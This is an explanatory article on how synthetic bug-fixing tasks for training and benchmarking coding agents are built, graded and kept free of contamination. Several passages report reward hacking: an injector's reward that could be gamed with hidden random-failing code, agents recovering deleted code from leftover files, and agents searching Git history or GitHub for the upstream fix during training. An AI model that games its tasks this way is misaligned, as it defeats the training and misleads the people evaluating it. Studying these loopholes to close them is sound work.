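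The weakening patch hides the bug, as if the project had never had a proper test for it. Suppose the injector has swapped the two blocks in `days_in_february`. It could then loosen the test for 2023 so that both 28 and 29 days pass. The solver receives the broken code with the loosened test, and instead of an issue text it sees the weakening patch in reverse:

```diff
 def test_february_2023():
-    assert days_in_february(2023) in (28, 29)
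+    assert days_in_february(2023) == 28
```

The solver gets a fixed message saying that somebody is improving the tests in this way and that the code doesn't pass them yet, so it knows part of what the grader will check. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage repairs that fit only the visible tests, though they did not observe it. They had tried having the model write ordinary issue texts, but these often copied the tests, made little sense or resembled one another.

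Before the solver sees a task, the pipeline runs a series of *consistency checks*:

- The listed test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The parser must read the test output correctly, and enough tests must pass on the original code.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- The weakening patch must make some of those failing tests pass again.
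- Every file in the bug patch must contribute to the failure.

The last check is called *inverse mutation testing*. Ordinary mutation testing introduces small bugs into a program to see whether its tests fail. The inverse version starts with the broken program and repairs one file at a time, leaving the others broken. Each repair must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the file was part of the bug. Otherwise, the pipeline rejects the whole artifact.

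This check stops the injector from padding a bug with irrelevant edits, but it can also reject a real bug. Suppose two files are broken and every failing test needs both of them. Repairing either file alone fixes no tests, so the check rejects the bug, even though the solver would have to repair both files. The check therefore favours bugs in which repairing any one of the broken files fixes at least one test.

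When Wei and colleagues simply told the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. They got better tasks by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to look through the project's history and undo earlier changes. In both cases, the model also has to fix the rest of the project so that it still runs. Their preferred setup picks one of the two instructions at random for each task. The pipeline deletes the history before the solver starts, so only the injector can use it.

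The pipeline also creates tasks from failed repairs by applying the solver's unsuccessful patch on top of the original bug. The solver then has to repair the resulting code. Wei and colleagues call these combined bugs *higher-order bugs*, and they stop after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on how many of the solver's attempts succeed, usually out of eight:

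| Outcome | Injector's reward |
|---|---|
| The artifact fails a consistency check | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds, or all of them do | −0.8 |
| A share *s* of the attempts succeeds | 1 − 1.8*s* |

A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns the injector a reward of 0.775, one that it repairs four times earns 0.1, and anything easier earns a negative reward. The injector should therefore make bugs that are hard, but not so hard that every attempt fails. If the solver has a 5% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, and the injector's reward is then −0.8. The average reward is highest when the chance of success is about 0.25, close to the 0.2 or so that Wei and colleagues read from their graph. In practice, tuning difficulty this way added little, since a reward based only on the consistency checks worked almost as well.

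The reward also has loopholes. In theory, an injector could add code that fails at random about three times in four, then scramble the project so thoroughly that the solver could never find that code. The injector would receive close to the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. It could also keep producing one type of bug and hide it better each time. Wei and colleagues recommend using many different projects and ending the injector's training before it discovers such strategies.

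It makes sense to penalise bugs that always or never get solved, because the solver learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. This happened often in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Of the 63 injected tasks examined, with four attempts each, the solver failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on 3, leaving 13 with mixed results.

SWE-growth adds a stronger model as a teacher. A task counts as useful if the solver always fails but the teacher succeeds at least twice in four attempts, because the solver can then imitate the teacher. A task also counts if the solver sometimes succeeds but the teacher succeeds more often. The injector first trains on examples such as reversed pull requests. It then earns a reward of 1 for each useful task and nothing for a valid task that is not useful, and it loses up to 1 point for a faulty task. SWE-growth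 relies on more human material than Wei and colleagues' system because it starts from 101 resolved issues that already have working environments and specified tests.

### Taking out a whole feature

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feature deletion, one of several methods the company used to create tasks for its coding model. An agent receives a project with a large set of tests and deletes code and files so that one testable feature disappears while the rest still works. In the calendar library, for example, the agent might delete all the code that calculates public holidays. The model in training then has to write the feature again, and its reward depends on the test results.

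Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor, but does not say how many of them were made by deleting code or what filters it applied. It reports that the model sometimes recovered deleted code from leftover files.

Deletion makes the task description more important. If the tests call a function named `next_holiday`, an agent that names its function `find_holiday` will fail, however good its code is. SWE-bench's builders dropped tasks with this problem, but nearly every deletion task could have it. Wei and colleagues give their solver the tests, so it can read the names there. Cursor does not explain in its announcement how it handles this.

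Baidu's *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system with several task generators, includes a similar method. It uses the tests to find a group of related functions, removes their code and keeps the original as the reference solution. Two agents then write the missing information into a requirements document, which lists the public functions and how they should behave but not how to implement them. The grading tests stay hidden.

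### Hundreds of thousands of bugs

The largest of these collections comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. For the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) started with datasets that already had working containers and tests, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. The team then added new bugs by applying fixed rules, changing the code's meaning and having a model rewrite the code. It extended these methods beyond Python and produced about 800,000 tasks in at least nine programming languages.

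The pipeline keeps a bug if it makes existing tests fail and undoing it makes them pass again. Undoing the bug restores the original code, so the second condition mainly catches tests that fail at random. Unlike SWE-smith's original procedure, Qwen's also takes the test files that trigger the bug out of the task.

SWE-Hub uses a shared parser to find functions, loops and conditions in many programming languages. To add a language, a developer writes a settings file that describes its syntax instead of a new set of programs. Baidu concedes that the resulting bugs tend to be local and are sometimes trivial.

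A separate Bug Agent looks for code that other parts of the project depend on. It chooses a believable reason for an edit, such as making a loop faster, and rewrites the code so that something fails elsewhere. Another agent writes the issue text from a user's point of view, and a filter rejects the text if it names the changed function as the cause or suggests a fix.

### What each method needs from the tests

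All of these methods need tests that already exist, but they use them at different stages.

| Method | Use of the tests before or during injection | Condition for keeping the task |
|---|---|---|
| BugPilot | the agent can run them while adding the feature | at least one test fails |
| SWE-at-Scale | none | at least one passing test now fails |
| SWE-Synth | often guide the choice of function | at least one test fails |
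| SWE-TRACE | determine the choice of function and guide the bug | a repeatable failure, plus further filters |
| Self-play SWE-RL | the injector finds them and selects a set | enough tests fail, and every changed file matters |
| SWE-growth | come with each source issue | the chosen tests fail and the others still pass |
| Feature deletion | the project must have a large set | not stated |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | come with the existing datasets | tests fail, and undoing the bug repairs them |
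| SWE-Hub's Bug Agent | guide the choice of code | at least one passing test now fails |

Self-play SWE-RL appears to need the least from a project, but it cannot produce tasks from one without a working test suite. Its consistency checks require test files from the original project and a minimum number of passing tests. Wei and colleagues say that they do not assume access to existing tests, but this is true only in the sense that nobody has to tell the injector where the tests are.

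Choosing targets by their tests saves work, but it doesn't extend training to untested code. If no test checks the length of February, SWE-smith may break the function that computes it and then discard the bug, while SWE-TRACE will probably never target that function. Either way, the agent gets no practice fixing it. Chen and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. Baidu calls it the "Verification Coverage Paradox", in which existing tests may be least able to confirm the most serious and subtle faults.

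Baidu proposes having a model write a new test when a believable bug causes no existing test to fail. The new test would pass on the original code and fail on the damaged version. For February, it could check for 28 days in 2023. This would make untested parts of a project usable for training, but it would also treat the original code as correct, and undiscovered bugs are most likely in code without tests. If the original already had the wrong number of days, the new test could pass only with the wrong answer.

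## How R2E-Gym builds tasks from commits without human issues

*R2E-Gym* builds its tasks from the versions of a project's code before and after a repair. A model that writes tests for untested code has to know what the code should do, and it can often learn this from the two versions, because the earlier one shows the fault and the later one shows the intended behaviour. The paper's first author, Naman Jain, later wrote Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

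SWE-bench uses a repair only if somebody reported the bug in an issue and the pull request that resolved it also changed test files. Many repairs don't meet these conditions. In the calendar library, for example, a developer might once have noticed that 1900 counted as a leap year and changed a single line:

```diff
 def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
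```

SweGen, the procedure behind R2E-Gym, can turn a commit titled "handle century years" into a task even though the developer never opened an issue, because a model supplies the issue and anything else the developer left out.

| Part of the task | SWE-bench | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | the project before a pull request | the project before a commit |
| Reference solution | the pull request's changes to the code | the commit's changes to the code |
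| Fail-to-pass tests | the developer's | the developer's, or a model's if the commit has none |
| Issue text | a user's | a model's |

### Which commits qualify

The researchers used a search service for GitHub repositories to find Python projects with many commits, then extracted the history of each one. Most commits would make poor tasks, since some only edit documentation and others reorganise half the program. A set of rules therefore selects small changes to the code:

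| Feature of the commit | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Files changed, not counting tests | 5 |
| Lines edited in those files | 100 |
| Functions, classes and similar units added in them | 3 |
| Units edited in them | 3 |
| Units deleted from them | 1 |
| Statements changed | 10 |
| Length of the patch | 2,000 characters |

R2E-Gym's bugs are historical, but the last two limits are strict enough to exclude the large repairs in that history. Two thousand characters is about 50 lines of 40 characters, and some of those lines are normally unchanged context around each edit. The average SWE-bench fix is about 33 lines and could easily involve more than ten statements.

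The rules also favour commits whose code changes and test changes match, and a model judge removes further candidates. The researchers wanted improvements as well as bug fixes, so some tasks require the agent to add something the program never had.

### Getting the old versions to run

Each task starts from a different commit, so R2E-Gym has the installation problem that SWE-smith avoids by using one recent snapshot per project. The researchers read the dependencies listed in each project's files, looked for likely conflicts and chose several combinations of versions to try.

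R2E-Gym's example script for pandas first tries Python 3.7 with NumPy 1.17, a library for numerical work. If that fails, it tries Python 3.8 with NumPy 1.20, and then Python 3.10 with NumPy 1.26. The script stops at the first combination that works, so people have to choose combinations for each project but don't have to find out in advance which versions suit each commit. The researchers describe the process as "semi-manual" and hard to scale, which is probably why the collection covers only 13 projects, compared with SWE-smith's 128.

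Each container image takes up 300 to 500 megabytes, according to the instructions for *R2E-Gym*. The full set would take up 2.4 to 4.1 terabytes if the images shared no files. SWE-Gym uses more than that for under a third as many tasks, while SWE-smith uses about a tenth as much.

### Finding a test, or writing one

Once both versions run, SweGen looks for fail-to-pass tests as SWE-bench does. If the century commit came with a test that checks that February 1900 has 28 days, the task can use that test.

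If the commit has no suitable test, a model writes one. This resembles a step in Agentless, a repair system in which a model writes a test to reproduce the bug described in an issue. In Agentless, the model must infer the correct behaviour from the issue, whereas SweGen also gives the model the developer's fix. The model can then write a test for 1900 because the new line excludes that year.

Such a test may still accept wrong repairs, or require a detail found only in the developer's version. The filter favours commits with matching tests, so many of the tasks probably use developer-written tests.

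R2E-Gym's grader is unusually strict. According to *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning for coding agents, it stores the expected outcome of every test and gives the reward only if the results from the agent's version match every one. Other graders, including the one for SWE-rebench, check only the tests on their fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.

### Writing the issue from the fix

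A programmer normally reads an issue and then writes a fix. In *back-translation*, a model starts from the fix and writes an issue that could have led to it. When the model saw only the code change, the results were often too general. For the century commit, it might write:

> Leap years are not calculated correctly in some cases.

This is true, but it doesn't say which years are wrong. The researchers noticed that people often include a failing test or an error trace in their bug reports, so they gave the model the fail-to-pass tests and the output from running them. If a test calls `days_in_february(1900)` and reports that 29 is not equal to 28, the model can be more exact:

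> `days_in_february(1900)` returns 29. 1900 wasn't a leap year, so I expected 28.

The code change contains only the general rule. The failing test adds a specific input, the wrong result and the right one, which is most of what a useful bug report needs. Using the test also keeps the issue text close to what the grader will check. A commit may have several effects, and a model given only the code could describe one that no test covers. The researchers offer this as an observation and don't measure how much the tests improve the text.

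The full prompt contains the commit message, the changes to code and tests, the test results before and after the fix, the failed assertions and some example issues. The model is instructed to write a short text in simple language that gives the input that causes the failure and the expected result, and to avoid vague phrases such as "certain data". It should include a few lines of test code, but it may not name the test functions or files or reveal the solution.

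Using the tests also lets R2E-Gym keep tasks that SWE-bench would reject. In one task from Orange, a data-analysis program, the issue text reports that Python cannot import a function called `table_to_frame`, apparently because the original commit introduced that function. The agent doesn't have to guess the function's name because the issue text includes it.

The issue text may leave out behavior that the tests check, because when several tests fail, the model is instructed to concentrate on the most informative one or a few representative ones. Suppose the century commit also made the library reject year 0, and a second test checks this. An agent that reads only about 1900 has no reason to change how the library handles year 0, so it gets no reward for correctly fixing the reported bug. Conversely, if there is only one test and the issue text repeats it, an agent could pass by returning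 28 for 1900 while leaving 1800 wrong.

### Two published examples

One of the paper's examples comes from aiohttp, a library for web applications in which each address can have a named route. The library should accept route names with both dots and colons, but it rejects `test.test:test`. The issue text includes code that reproduces the problem, the exact error message and the rule that names should follow, so an agent could start work without guessing what the user meant.

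The text also says that the error appeared after the project merged a branch called 0.18, and it refers to a "recent commit". A library user would be unlikely to include these details. The model presumably took them from the commit message, and they give an agent that can read the project's history a hint about where to look.

The other example, from the image library Pillow, reveals more of the solution. Its title is "Calling `load()` Before `draft()` Causes `draft()` to Fail for JPEG Images". According to the description, `thumbnail()` makes the two calls in this order and should use `draft()` before loading the image. The model was told not to reveal the solution, but an agent can read this, find the two calls and try swapping them. The example code only creates a thumbnail and doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A person who had only noticed high memory use would probably have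 written a much less helpful report.

The reference solution can also be misleading, because developers often tidy up other code in the same commit as a bug fix. SweGen's *patch minimisation* step removes parts of the change one at a time and checks whether the tests still pass, leaving a smaller set of edits that is enough to fix the bug. The researchers use these edits to measure whether a model can find the right place in the code.

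### How many tasks this yields

R2E-Gym contains 8,135 tasks from 13 projects. For training, the researchers removed the three projects that also appear in SWE-bench, which had supplied 44% of the tasks. This left 4,578 tasks from 10 projects.

According to *R2E-Gym*, working from commits yields over 2.5 times as many tasks as relying on GitHub issues. The full collection is more than three times the size of SWE-Gym, but part of that difference could come from the choice of projects. The method produces more tasks per project, with an average of 458 training tasks compared with about 220 in SWE-Gym. It does little to increase the variety of projects, of which SWE-Gym has 11.

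R2E-Gym excludes SWE-bench projects from the 4,578 training tasks, a step it calls decontamination. This keeps the agent from training on the projects later used to test it. However, the underlying language model may already have seen the fixes for the training tasks, because those commits were public long before R2E-Gym used them.

### The repair is still in the history

The bug and its fix in each R2E-Gym task come from the project's commit history, regardless of how the issue text and tests were written. Every task therefore has an upstream fix, as do the reversed pull requests in SWE-smith. The instructions for *R2E-Gym* list a function that retrieves the original commit for a task.

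A commit with no linked issue is somewhat harder to look up. The century fix has no issue number to search for, no discussion quoting a user's complaint, and perhaps no pull request. The new issue text may also share few words with the commit message. But an agent with the project's complete history can still search for changes to `is_leap` or open a later version of the file.

Whether an agent can do this inside the released containers depends on which commits they include. *R2E-Gym*'s description of the installation process doesn't mention removing later ones. Liu and colleagues trained on R2E-Gym, an expanded SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, and report that most of their training collections came with complete histories, but they don't say which. That means at least two of the three, so R2E-Gym's containers probably include the fix. In the containers Liu and colleagues describe, the project's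 main branch is typically thousands of commits ahead of the agent's starting point, and one Git command lists all of those commits.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing these commits, and counted the attempts in which it ran a Git command that accessed commits made after the starting point. The share rose from about 5% at training step 10 to 99% by step 200, and they reported a gain of 0.30 in average reward. This fits Gui's suspicion that training on leaky containers teaches agents to search for the fix. The researchers don't name the tasks they used, so the run can't settle the question about R2E-Gym's containers.

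For their main experiments, they deleted all branches, tags and links to the online repository, then ran Git's clean-up routine. This clean-up can fail without stopping the training run. In an earlier run, the clean-up was missing for 240 steps before a check for leftover branches and links revealed it.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a different safeguard: the environment intercepts Git commands used to look for the solution and returns a warning. When the researchers lifted this restriction after training, the agent did slightly worse, which they attribute to its lack of practice with such searches. However, the commits remain on the disk, where some models in Gui's experiment also looked.

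R2E-Gym's agent had no internet access during training. Anyone who uses the tasks with internet access has to block GitHub as well as clean up the local history. In an audit reported in *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents working on OpenSWE, another collection of repair tasks, fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, even though the local history had been cleaned up. An R2E-Gym task may have no pull request, but a fresh copy of the repository still contains the fix.

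## How SWE-rebench collects recent issues, and how long they stay fresh

R2E-Gym used combinations of library versions chosen by hand for each project, which limited it to 13 projects. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud-computing company Nebius used a language model to choose the versions instead. Their pipeline turns resolved issues into tasks without a person looking at each project, so they can rerun it as new issues accumulate. They use it to build a large training set and to supply a public leaderboard with tasks that the tested models are unlikely to have seen.

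### From an issue to a task

SWE-rebench used GitHub Archive, a public log of daily activity on GitHub, to find about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues opened before 1 May 2025. The pull requests came from more than 30,000 repositories written mainly in Python. It took the code changes from local copies of the repositories because GitHub limits how many queries a program can send.

The first filters resemble SWE-bench's. Among other things, the pull request must resolve only one issue and change 1 to 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained after this filtering.

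SWE-rebench also corrects a flaw in how SWE-bench extracts the fix. SWE-bench compares the code at the start of a pull request with the code after the merge. If another developer's work reached the main code in between, that work can end up in the reference solution and its tests in the grader. SWE-rebench instead compares the starting code with the last commit of the pull request itself, if that commit still exists.

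Then comes installation. Candidates from the same minor version of a project share one setup, so versions 2.3.1 and 2.3.4 of the calendar library would both count as 2.3. The model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, looks through the list of files, picks up to ten that may contain installation instructions, reads them and writes a recipe:

```json
{
  "python": "3.9",
  "install": "pip install -e .[dev]",
  "pip_packages": ["pytest"],
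  "test_cmd": "pytest"
}
```

A script follows the recipe, and if something fails, the model reads the error log and corrects the recipe. The model writes up to three recipes per task. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, three recipes per task were enough to set up 8. An agent that could run commands and see the results also set up 8, in a single try, but it used far more computing, so the researchers kept the simpler method. In the full run, 31% of the repositories had a working recipe for at least one task.

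The pipeline then runs the pull request's tests before and after the fix, as SWE-bench's builders do, and drops the candidate if any test still fails after the fix. It also records the exact version of every installed library so that later rebuilds produce the same environment.

| Stage | Left after the stage | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 | |
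| Filters on the issue and the pull request | about 153,400 | 34% |
| Working installation and valid tests | 21,336 | 14% |

The 21,336 tasks in SWE-rebench come from 3,468 repositories, compared with 11 in SWE-Gym. A model fine-tuned on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified labels each task with predictions of whether the issue is clear, how hard the task is and whether the tests are fair. These labels are often wrong. SWE-rebench doesn't remove any tasks based on them, but includes them so that people training agents can do their own filtering.

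Every task also has a creation date, so a trainer or tester can pick out recent ones. The collection as a whole isn't recent. The sample task that Badertdinov and colleagues print in full dates from December 2019. SWE-rebench differs from earlier mined collections mostly in its size, its variety and its continuing additions.

### What changed in version 2

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the pipeline from Python to 20 languages. Python and Go each supply about a fifth of the new tasks. The researchers published counts for every stage:

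| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Include tests and have a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Come from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Install, and have a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Have a clear issue text | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Give the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

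SWE-rebench keeps about one pull request in 900. Requiring a linked issue removes nine-tenths of the pull requests that have tests, and the installation step removes 93% of those left after the repository filter.

An agent now installs each project, as in SWE-smith. On 103 test projects in ten languages, the best agent set up the environment correctly 27% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for a fixed sequence of model calls like the one in version 1. With ten attempts, the agent reached 63%. To save money, the team allowed only one attempt per repository in the main run, so many of the discarded projects could probably be recovered with more attempts. The run cost about $1,900 in model fees and took 26,400 hours of container building. The images take up 26 terabytes, roughly 90 times as much space as SWE-smith's.

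Version 2 also uses some quality judgements to reject tasks. Three models rate each issue text, and the pipeline drops the task unless all three rate it clear enough to work from.

The diagnostics came from a trial in which seven models attempted 300 tasks in five languages. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with a resolve rate of 25%. The researchers read the attempts and found that some failures had little to do with ability. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue, and some issues relied on a web page that the agent might be unable to open. In other cases, a repair fixed the reported bug but broke a test of something else, which may be a fair reason to fail it. A model now labels every task for problems like these. On a small sample, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean and 6% of those labelled problematic, counting a task as solved if at least one of three tries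 succeeded. The researchers also added descriptions of the functions that the tests call, which solves the naming problem but gives the agent a little information about the tests.

A second collection doesn't require a linked issue. It contains more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests in projects that the agent had already managed to install, and a model writes the issue text from the developer's description and the code change. Like R2E-Gym's issue texts, these sometimes hint at the repair. When another model checked 509 texts written this way, it found some implementation detail in 23% and an outright solution in 2.4%. Badertdinov and colleagues describe this collection as larger but less trustworthy. They haven't trained an agent on either collection.

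### Two live benchmarks

The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses a filtered subset of the collected tasks. Its first edition had 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all based on issues opened in 2025. It excluded tasks labeled as highly difficult and tasks whose fix changed more than three files or contained more than 500 words. Nebius ran every model itself, five times, with the same simple agent and instructions. It marked a score as possibly contaminated if any of the issues predated the model's release. This rule is cautious because a model's training data normally ends some months before its release.

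Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard* now lists 860 Python tasks. Although they are sorted by month, new tasks now arrive in larger batches instead of small monthly updates, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. The batch for March, April and part of May 2026 had 110 tasks.

SWE-bench-Live is a similar project at Microsoft. It started with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025 (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-bench Goes Live!*). An agent installs each task separately. The researchers put a filter, which they call the time machine, in front of Python's package catalogue. It hides every release later than the base commit, to keep the agent from installing libraries that are too new for the old code.

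In September 2025, the maintainers of SWE-bench-Live decided to add 50 checked issues a month to the full set, and in 2026 they added other programming languages and Windows tasks. The monthly additions keep the full set fresh, but the maintainers also froze two smaller subsets so that scores on them stay comparable. The frozen "lite" subset contains issues from October 2024 to March 2025, so it is now as exposed to memorisation as any other public benchmark of that age.

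### What freshness protects against

Suppose the calendar library's leap-day bug was reported and fixed in November 2025. A model whose training data ends in September 2025 cannot have been trained on the fix. If it repairs the bug without outside help, it has worked out the repair, using whatever its training data contained about the library in general.

Older tasks offer no such assurance. In *SaltBench* (2026), a study of ways to compare software-development methods, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 15 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On two of them, it wrote lines of the upstream fix before opening anything that could have shown them. It still failed both tasks after using all 40 of its allowed model calls, so a model can remember part of an answer without getting any reward.

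Using recent issues doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix online. The November fix is already public, so an agent with web access can fetch it, as Opus 4.8 fetched older fixes in Cursor's audit.

### Memory or difficulty?

If models remember old benchmarks, they should do worse on fresh tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025:

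| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

All seven scores fell, and the drops for the two DeepSeek models are far too large to be chance. The researchers conclude that some scores on the older benchmark might be inflated. The best hint of this is in the top two rows, where DeepSeek's March release beat its December release by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but was slightly behind it on the fresh tasks. On SWE-rebench tasks from January, however, the March release was 2.6 points ahead. The published percentages fit only about 105 to 117 tasks in each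 period, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

A model's score can differ by several points between two sets of tasks even when it was trained on neither. GPT-4.1 was the only model to do noticeably worse on the March and April tasks than on the January ones, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. Its stated training cutoff is June 2024, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, so both sets were new to it.

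The two benchmarks differ in screening as well as age. People screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear issues and unfair tests, whereas a model screened SWE-rebench. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text, and that this alone could lower the scores. Repair size is a less likely explanation, because the leaderboard excludes large repairs.

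SWE-bench-Live allows a better test of whether a model relies on remembered fixes. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both benchmarks with the same settings. The agent solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Its resolve rate hardly changed between issues from early 2024 and those from early 2025, around the time of the model's release. If the model had been relying on remembered fixes, it should have done better on the older issues.

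Familiarity with the projects doesn't explain much either. The agent solved 23% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, and 19% of the others. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are overfitted to those repositories. But the first group has only 216 tasks, so the difference could be chance, and 23% is still little more than half of 43.2%.

Difficulty, however, has a large effect. The average fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench, according to *AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running agents. A few huge fixes raise the SWE-bench-Live average, and its median is only 24 lines. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% of those with more than 100 lines or at least three files, and none with seven files or more.

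This doesn't rule out memory. An ordinary fix from 2024 may appear in the training data once, while copies of the SWE-bench tasks are all over the web, so a model could remember the benchmark well and the other fix not at all. To estimate the effect roughly, *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks that its tool classed as contaminated and recalculated the ten best scores on SWE-bench Verified. The scores fell by at most 11.8% in relative terms, although they fell by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. A reduction of 11.8% would take Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.2% to about 38%, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the gap. This is only an indication, because the submissions used various models and the tool may miss cases. Still, contamination seems to explain some of the gap, and harder, messier tasks most of it.

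### When a fresh task expires

A task is fresh only in relation to a particular model. Qwen reports that the pretraining data for Qwen3-Coder-Next runs to 30 September 2025. If somebody reported and fixed the leap-day bug in August 2025, the task isn't fresh for this model. If both happened in November, it is. For a later model, the November task has expired as well:

| Issue and fix both published in | Qwen3-Coder-Next (cutoff September 2025) | Claude Opus 4.8 (cutoff January 2026) | A model with a June 2026 cutoff |
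|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | expired | expired | expired |
| November 2025 | fresh | expired | expired |
| April 2026 | fresh | fresh | expired |
| August 2026 | fresh | fresh | fresh |

The August fix could be in Qwen3-Coder-Next's training data in almost the same form as a SWE-rebench task. Qwen converts merged pull requests into training examples, each with a description of the problem (from the linked issue if there is one), the code before the change and the developer's edit. It removes examples that overlap with the benchmarks it plans to report, but that doesn't help a trainer who wants to use other pull requests from the same period as practice tasks.

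Even the November task is less certain than the table suggests, because Qwen also trained the model after pretraining on tasks built from "recent GitHub data", and its report gives no end date for those. Later training data can run months past the pretraining cutoff. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pretraining data ends in September 2025 and the later training data in May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. The later date is the safer cutoff to use, if the developer publishes it. The review found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or Qwen, although the Qwen3-Coder-Next report does give one for pretraining.

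Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't give a reliable date. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of the software around coding models, asked a DeepSeek model several times and got July 2023, October 2023 and July 2024, so it used published cutoffs instead. The latest among its models was 31 January 2026, for Opus 4.8. It added a 30-day buffer and counted only tasks from 2 March 2026 onwards as fresh. It also checked before each run that the provider was serving the right model, because a model with a March 2026 cutoff, substituted without notice, could have been trained on some of those tasks.

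A benchmark can replace expired tasks with new ones, but a training set is harder to replace. All 21,336 tasks in the original SWE-rebench come from issues opened before May 2025, so none is fresh for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Version 2 covers 2014 to 2025, which leaves at most three months of fresh tasks for that model and none for Opus 4.8. Version 2 averages about 220 tasks per month over those 12 years. Recent months may well supply more, but a trainer who accepted only tasks from the last six months would probably have one or two thousand instead of 32,000.

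A company that reuses one collection for several generations of models therefore loses the protection, even if the collection never changes. Each new model is trained on later data, which may include the fixes, the task files and other people's published solutions. The trainer can throw out old tasks each time or accept that the model may remember some of them. Accepting this may be reasonable, since models don't necessarily memorise expired tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a file-guessing test, similar to the one by Prathifkumar and colleagues, in which models scored up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other repositories. Models probably remember less from little-known projects, but a trainer can't tell from the dates which expired tasks a model remembers.

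### Why not use bugs that nobody has fixed?

An open issue has no fix for an agent to remember or look up, but the agent's solution is hard to grade. Suppose an open issue reports that a calendar library gives the wrong week number for 1 January. None of the existing tests checks this case, so they all pass on the faulty code, and a grader that used them would give full marks to an agent that changed nothing.

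SWE-rebench drops every pull request that doesn't change the tests, because the test that could tell a correct fix from an incorrect one usually comes in the same pull request as the fix. Of the finished pull requests collected for version 2, 71% fail this requirement.

A model could write a test from the issue text alone. The test would fail on the faulty code, but so would a test that expected the wrong result, such as an incorrect week number. Without a correct version of the program, nobody can tell the two apart. R2E-Gym's test writer can check against the developer's fix, and the makers of injected bugs can check against the original code. The user who reported the issue may also be mistaken, and the maintainers may close it without changing anything. Once the maintainers merge a fix, there is a confirmed bug and a correct version to test against, but the answer is also online.

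### Private code and newly written tasks

One alternative is to use fixes that never become public. CursorBench, which Cursor uses to compare models, consists of tasks from real sessions in its code editor, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The commentary *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the tool Cursor Blame traces finished code back to a programmer's request to the agent. This gives Cursor a request and an accepted result without any public issue or pull request. According to Jain, a practical advantage of such tasks is that the agent can keep its web access and work as it normally would.

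But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and Cursor sells some of the models it ranks. Private code can also leak if it is handled badly. *Harness or Model?* kept its repository tasks private too, but warns that this doesn't rule out every way they could enter a model's training data.

The other way is to have people invent the task. Datacurve, a company that makes training data, did this for its benchmark DeepSWE. (An open coding model trained on R2E-Gym in 2025 is also called DeepSWE.) The benchmark has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote each task from scratch and never submitted the solution to the original project, so no merged fix exists. The agents also have no internet access.

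DeepSWE also avoids the problem with open issues, because people write its grading tests by hand. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page contrasts these with tests "shipped with an existing fix". The handwritten tests check what the program does and don't require a particular implementation. Somebody who knows the codebase well has to design each change, solve it and write a fair test for it, which partly explains why there are 113 tasks and not 32,000.

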